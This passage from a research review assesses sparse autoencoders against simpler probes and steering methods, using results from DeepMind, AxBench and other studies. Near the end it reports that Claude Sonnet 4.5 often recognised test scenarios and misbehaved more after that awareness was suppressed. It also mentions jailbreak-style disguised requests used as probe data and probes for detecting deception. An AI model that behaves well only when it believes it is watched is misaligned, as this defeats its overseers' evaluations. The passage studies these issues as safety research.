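Neither synthetic test can settle Heimersheim's question. Both use activations built as sparse sums of features, which is the assumption behind SAEs, and neither includes a network that uses those features. The giraffe problem can't arise, because there is no later computation that might use height and tail length instead. Chanin also couldn't check automated interpretation or RAVEL this way, since both need real language.

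### Do the results count against SAEs?

One defence of SAEs is that the random-network results show a fault in automated interpretation, not in SAEs. Heap and colleagues largely agree, and say their results don't show that SAEs fail to learn meaningful features. Some of their examples support this. One latent from a random model was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving" and "Tony Stark", but the machine-written label described people or entities with authority over something. A better labelling method would have identified the latent as a detector for one token. But this defence also weakens the original case that latents are real units, which relied heavily on high label scores. It also doesn't explain why partly random SAEs perform almost as well as fully trained ones on probing.

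A second defence is that a random network still carries real structure from its input, so an SAE that finds this structure is working correctly. That is right, and the equation for Wx shows how the structure can survive random weights. This is a good defence of SAEs as tools for analysing text. But it also means that a latent can be clear, accurate and unrelated to anything the model learned, so researchers who make claims about a model need evidence beyond the latent's examples.

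Interventions can provide some of that evidence. When researchers suppressed Claude 3 Sonnet's error latent, the model ignored a bug in a program. Nobody could repeat that experiment on an untrained model, because it has no useful behaviour to change. Interventions are therefore a stronger test than labels, but they can succeed with the wrong unit. In Bushnaq's drawing model, adding the "giraffe" direction would set all fifty attributes to suitable values and the model would draw a giraffe, even though the second half of the network has no unit for giraffes.

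### What would a passing result look like?

Korznikov and colleagues recommend that designers of a new SAE also train the three partly random versions on the same data with the same settings. The designers should then score all four, preferably over several seeds, on the measures they cite as evidence of real features. Korznikov and colleagues would judge the gap on each measure separately rather than give an overall pass or fail, but they would count a large lead over the random versions as stronger evidence of real features. Heap and colleagues' work suggests adding a randomised language model to the comparison. A convincing SAE would find many latents that are both abstract and well described in the trained model, and few or none in the random one.

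Heimersheim proposes a more direct test. Someone receives five real latents and five made-up directions with similar properties, and has to tell them apart using the model and perhaps one prompt, but no dataset. The chance of identifying all five real latents by guessing is 1 in 252. Telling them apart should be possible if the model's weights treat feature directions differently from other directions, as they do in Elhage and colleagues' toy networks. The made-up directions must lie in the same part of the activation space as the real ones, since otherwise the test might show only that latents point where activations vary most.

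Researchers could also test the Wikipedia example by training two small models, one with Wikipedia and one without, and then training an SAE on each using the same text. A latent for Wikipedia's citation format would probably reflect the text if it appeared equally clearly in both SAEs, but would depend on something the model had learned if it appeared only in the SAE for the model trained on Wikipedia.

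An intervention can identify the unit a model uses only if it separates things that normally occur together. If a model stores facts about giraffes under a single "giraffe" feature, it should still apply them to a short, furry giraffe. If it recognises giraffes only by their attributes, changing the height and fur should make it treat the animal as something else.

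## Whether the features beat simpler methods on practical tasks

Researchers can test whether SAEs are useful by choosing a task that matters for its own sake, such as detecting harmful requests, and comparing an SAE with whatever they would otherwise use. They don't need to know the model's true features to do this.

For detection, the usual baseline is a dense probe, a linear probe that reads the whole activation. If the harmful examples in a training set happen to be longer than the harmless ones, a dense probe may partly learn to detect length, and it will then do worse on data where length is unrelated to harm. A sparse probe, which reads only a few latents, might avoid this mistake if those latents represent clear concepts.

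### Detecting harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this idea in work published in March 2025. They trained probes to detect whether a user intended harm, regardless of whether the model would comply. The probes were trained on 4,046 examples, using activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, and tested on 3,850 out-of-distribution examples from different sources. Both sets included harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards, and harmless requests that contained alarming text. The disguises in the test set did not appear in the training data.

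The researchers scored each probe by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5. The dense probe scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the out-of-distribution set. The best single latent could not fit the training data. Probes on about 20 latents fit it and did well on new examples of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the out-of-distribution set. The team had predicted the opposite, because they expected the SAE to help on unfamiliar data.

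The SAEs may have done worse than the dense probe because DeepMind had trained them on ordinary text laid out as user prompts, not on real conversations. Smith and colleagues therefore fine-tuned them on chat data, which closed about half the gap. Training new SAEs on chat data from the start worked no better.

They also trained dense probes on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation. With the original SAE, the score fell by less than 0.002 on familiar data but by 0.048 on the out-of-distribution set. With the fine-tuned SAE, the out-of-distribution drop was 0.039. These probes could use everything in the reconstruction, so the limit on the number of latents can't explain the drop. The SAE had lost information about harmful intent, and a test on familiar data would hardly have revealed it.

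The dense probe scored 0.999, which left almost no room for improvement, so the task could have shown that SAEs were worse but not that they were much better.

### A misleading question mark

The SAEs did help the team clean up its data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers looked at the examples and saw that only the harmless set contained questions, while the harmful examples were all instructions. They removed this and other formatting differences before running the final tests.

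Cleaning the data made the comparison somewhat unfair to the SAEs, because the dense probe also benefited. Without the cleaning, the dense probe might have learned to rely on question marks and done worse on new data. Smith and colleagues doubt they would have noticed the problem using only linear probes, unless they had read through the data.

But a probe can also reveal this kind of flaw if someone checks what it responds to. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) examined a dataset of texts written by people and by ChatGPT. A latent that responded mainly to full stops could tell them apart with an AUROC of 0.82, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. The researchers then ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text and found that it was also most active on punctuation. The SAE still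 has a practical advantage, since its latents often come with labels and examples that anyone can look up. It also splits a classifier's decision into several parts, whereas a probe gives only one direction to interpret.

### Probing 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 tasks, because a single task might happen to suit probes. The tasks include detecting front-page headlines, grammatical sentences and references to basketball players. The researchers ran their main tests on Gemma 2 9B and repeated the central ones on Llama 3.1 8B.

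The researchers tested whether adding SAE probes to the options would help someone who tries several methods on each dataset, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and then uses it on new data. With plenty of balanced training data, the SAE probe did best on validation data for 14 of the 113 datasets, but including it slightly lowered average performance on the test data. This can happen when an extra option does best on validation data by luck.

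The researchers then made the problems harder by using as few as two training examples, very unequal classes or deliberately wrong labels. A good set of concepts should help most under these conditions. In some of them, the SAE probe scored best in validation on as many as 40 datasets, but performance still did not improve meaningfully on average. SAE probes also often performed worse than logistic regression, a standard linear probe, when the researchers tested them on a different kind of text.

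One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, but this fell to 0.64 after the researchers translated the sentences into French, because the latent wasn't active on the French phrase at all. Its label, "mentions of living rooms", was accurate for the English examples, but nobody could have predicted from it that the latent would fail in French. Not every latent has this problem, since the one for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet worked across languages.

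In 2024, Anthropic reported a small advantage for SAE probes on one biology dataset. Its SAE probes used each latent's highest value in the prompt, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had mostly used only the last token. When they adopted Anthropic's approach on 60 datasets, the SAE probes' win rate rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when they compared the SAE probes with a stronger baseline, ordinary probes that used learned weights to combine information across tokens.

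The most interesting result in the SAE's favour comes from a dataset of sentences labelled by people as grammatical or ungrammatical. A single latent often differed from these labels, and many of the sentences it flagged really were ungrammatical. The researchers had three language models judge 1,000 sentences, and the majority verdict differed from 25% of the original labels. On those sentences, the latent matched the new judgements much more often than an ordinary probe did. This makes sense because the SAE was trained without the faulty labels, so it couldn't learn to copy them. However, the latent and the probe were about equally accurate overall, so the latent must have been worse on the sentences whose labels were right.

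A 2025 Oxford study by Lovis Heindrich and colleagues gave a less one-sided result. It tested how well latents and probes could detect whether a question could be answered from the text provided. Probes did better than latents on the kind of question used in training, but both methods were erratic on other kinds. Probes are therefore not always as robust as they were in DeepMind's experiment, and a good score on familiar data doesn't reliably predict how well either method will work on new data.

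### Steering towards a concept

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared methods for detecting concepts and steering towards them. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers across two Gemma 2 models. The concepts came from descriptions of SAE latents on Neuronpedia, so each one had a latent that supposedly represented it. A language model wrote labelled training texts for the methods that need examples.

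To test steering, the researchers gave the model ordinary instructions while pushing its activations towards a concept. A language model then rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept (c), followed the instruction (i) and read fluently (f). The overall score was the harmonic mean:

3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give an overall score of 1.5. If any rating is zero, the overall score is zero, so a method can't succeed by filling every answer with mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and ignoring the question.

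These are the averages across the four layers, with detection scored by AUROC:

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

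Difference in means takes the average activation on texts with the concept and subtracts the average on texts without it. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns from labelled examples a single direction used for both detection and steering.

The SAE did badly, but the results suggest that its labels were a large part of the problem. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to pick the latent, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. The dictionaries often contained a good detector for the concept, but choosing by label had picked the wrong latent. Wu and colleagues accept that shallow machine-written labels at least partly explain the SAE's poor results. The detection task was also fairly easy, since a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914.

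However, choosing a better detector did not improve steering. The mismatch between detection and steering was greater for the linear probe, which was one of the best detectors but steered worse than the SAE. A direction that separates texts with a concept from texts without it may not be the direction that makes a model write about that concept.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argued in *Steering LLMs?* that better labels would improve steering more than this suggests. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each latent, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active, and looked for the tag that this share predicted best. They then steered Gemma 2 9B with up to 50 of the best-matched latents. On several forums, the latents scored about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, but below prompting.

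This is good evidence that the original labels made SAEs look worse than they were, but weaker evidence that SAEs now match fine-tuning, because Jørgensen and Hansen compared their results with the original benchmark's LoRA score and did not train LoRA on their own concepts. Those concepts seem to have been easier, since prompting also did better on them. They also kept only the concepts for which they had found a well-matched latent. Someone who needs to steer towards a particular concept may find that the dictionary has no suitable latent for it.

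This paper's title claims that SAEs can beat simple baselines, but prompting, the simplest baseline, still performed better. The researchers describe steering with latents as "controlled damage" to the model and think it is mainly useful for checking labels. If steering with a latent labelled "baseball" makes a model write about baseball, the label is less likely to reflect a coincidence in the texts it was based on.

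### Do clearer latents steer better?

If latents with clear labels were closer to the model's own units, SAEs with clearer latents might steer better. To test this, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, trained 90 SAEs across five designs, six levels of sparsity and three language models. They scored each SAE on how well machine-written labels predicted its latents, and on steering, using the method from *AxBench*.

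The rank correlation between how clear an SAE's latents were and how well it steered was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.42. Leaving ties aside, this means that in about 65% of pairs of SAEs, the one with clearer latents also steered better. The correlation was strongest, at 0.54, among SAEs with about 50 active latents per token. It was slightly negative among those with 500 or more, though the samples were too small to distinguish this from zero.

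Some latents may be easy to label because they respond to something obvious in the input, but have little effect on what the model writes. In a 2025 preprint, Wang, Hu and colleagues therefore amplified each latent, measured how much this changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens, and steered with the latents that changed it most. They report that average steering scores rose from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma 2 2B, from 0.171 to 0.399 on Qwen 2.5 3B, and from 0.142 to 0.289 on Gemma 2 9B.

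These gains are large, but the researchers tried several groups of high-ranking latents and kept the best for each SAE, which probably inflates the result. They also report an average improvement of 52.5% over the best earlier method of choosing latents. The improvement appears smaller in the average scores for the three models, which rose by 41%, 37% and 13%.

The preprint reports that the link between clear labels and steering disappeared after this selection. However, its correlation of −0.07 is between label clarity and each SAE's percentage gain from selection. This doesn't show whether clearer SAEs steer better, because an SAE that starts with a low score can improve by a large percentage and still steer badly. The safer conclusion is that researchers who want to steer should test a latent's effect on the output directly rather than rely on how well its label describes the input.

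### Removing knowledge

Steering can also push a model away from a concept, which might remove dangerous knowledge without retraining. Eoin Farrell, Yeu-Tong Lau and Arthur Conmy tried this in 2024 with latents related to hazardous biology in small Gemma models. Setting the latents to zero did little, but setting them to negative values removed some of the knowledge. When the researchers used several latents at once, the side effects were at least as large as those of an existing unlearning method.

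Setting a few latents to zero leaves the SAE's other latents and its reconstruction error in place, and both may carry information about biology, so it isn't surprising that zeroing was not enough. A latent can be a good sign that the model is using some knowledge even if that knowledge also appears elsewhere.

### Why DeepMind changed course

Smith and colleagues found their own results disheartening, but not enough by themselves to change the team's research direction. They also considered the other groups' negative results on probing, steering and unlearning, Apollo Research's finding that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour, and the known faults of SAEs, such as absorption and missing features. They thought that if SAEs were a major advance, it should not have been so hard to find tasks where SAEs clearly outperformed other methods.

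SAEs had some successes, but the team considered most of them niche. For example, when labelled data were scarce, removing SAE latents was the best way to stop a model from writing regular expressions, a compact notation for text patterns. SAEs easily capture simple concepts like this one. The more promising successes involved discovery.

The team therefore made basic research on SAEs a lower priority and turned to other topics, including how models change during training and how reasoning models work. It kept SAEs as a tool, especially for investigating puzzling behaviour, and said it might return to researching them if someone fixed their main faults. It praised Matryoshka SAEs as a sign that this was possible. The team suspected that the field as a whole had invested too much in SAEs, but it did not say that everyone should stop working on them.

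This decision concerned how one team should spend its time, so it needed less evidence than a judgment about the method itself would. A team can reasonably stop working on a technique that works moderately well if it expects to learn more from other work.

### Would a perfect dictionary have done better?

Sam Marks, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, objected that the probing experiments tested whether classifiers work better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, rather than the quality of the SAEs. Even if an SAE split activations into exactly the right concepts and left nothing out, he wrote, sparse probes on its latents might not generalise much better than dense ones. Kantamneni and colleagues also concede that a model's "true" representations might give probes only a mild advantage.

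Some simple algebra supports him. Suppose a dictionary reconstructs every activation perfectly, so that x = Σ zⱼdⱼ (leaving out the offset). A dense probe with weights w then gives the score

w · x = Σ zⱼ (w · dⱼ)

The dense probe is therefore a weighted sum of all the latents. A sparse probe is the same kind of sum with most of the weights set to zero, which helps if those weights were picking up noise or false clues. But if harmful intent depends a little on each of 50 concepts, a probe limited to 20 of them will miss some of it, however good the dictionary is.

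The objection doesn't account for all of DeepMind's evidence. A perfect dictionary would lose nothing in reconstruction, so the drop of 0.048 on the out-of-distribution set is due to the SAE, not to sparse classifiers. Neel Nanda, one of the study's senior researchers, also replied that he would have been satisfied if SAE probes had come close to dense ones. He took the size of the gap to mean that the SAE had failed to find the right concepts, either because it was a poor SAE or because the model has no single concept of harmful intent. In the second case, the SAE may be working correctly but is still unsuited to the task.

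Marks would prefer tests in which a person uses the labels. In his example, a classifier predicts people's professions from short biographies, but has learned to rely on gender because the two are correlated in its training data. A researcher reads the labels of the latents the classifier uses and removes the latents about gender. An ordinary probe would need examples in which gender and profession are not correlated to learn the difference, but this method does not. The demonstration later turned out to be less impressive than it looked, as Marks acknowledges, because deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well.

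Marks still thinks interpretability has the most to offer on problems where nobody can label the examples a probe would need. For example, a model might tell people what it believes, or what it expects them to believe. The two differ only when the people are wrong, so labelling examples that distinguish them requires knowing when that is. One reply to Marks expresses doubt that this will arise much in practice if developers put as much effort into creating data as into interpretability. Both could be right about different tasks, because developers can easily write examples of harmful requests but would find it much harder to collect examples of a model being subtly dishonest about something they don't know.

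### Two cases outside the benchmarks

Anthropic used SAEs alongside a simpler method when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test, so its good behaviour might not have carried over to real use. According to its system card, researchers compared SAE latents in earlier and later versions of the model and found that those related to fake or suspicious content had become more active on the test scenarios during training. They then suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, partly with contrastive steering vectors, which are differences between the average activations on two contrasting sets of prompts. This made the model misbehave somewhat more often in some tests.

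This work solved a practical problem using a model's internals, so DeepMind's later praise for it is fair, but it was only partly a success for SAEs. The latents helped to show what training had changed. Once the researchers knew what they wanted to suppress, they could build a steering vector without an SAE, which is broadly consistent with the results in *AxBench*.

The clearest commercial case for SAE probes comes from Goodfire, which reported in 2025 that the Japanese internet company Rakuten was using them to find personal data in messages to its AI agents. The probes had to learn from artificial messages and then work on real ones, in both English and Japanese. Goodfire says SAE probes worked better on the real messages than probes on raw activations did, an advantage DeepMind had hoped for but did not find. But Goodfire sells interpretability services and ran the comparison itself.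 An independent test would be more convincing, particularly if it included the stronger multi-token probes that removed most of the SAE probes' lead in Kantamneni and colleagues' experiments.
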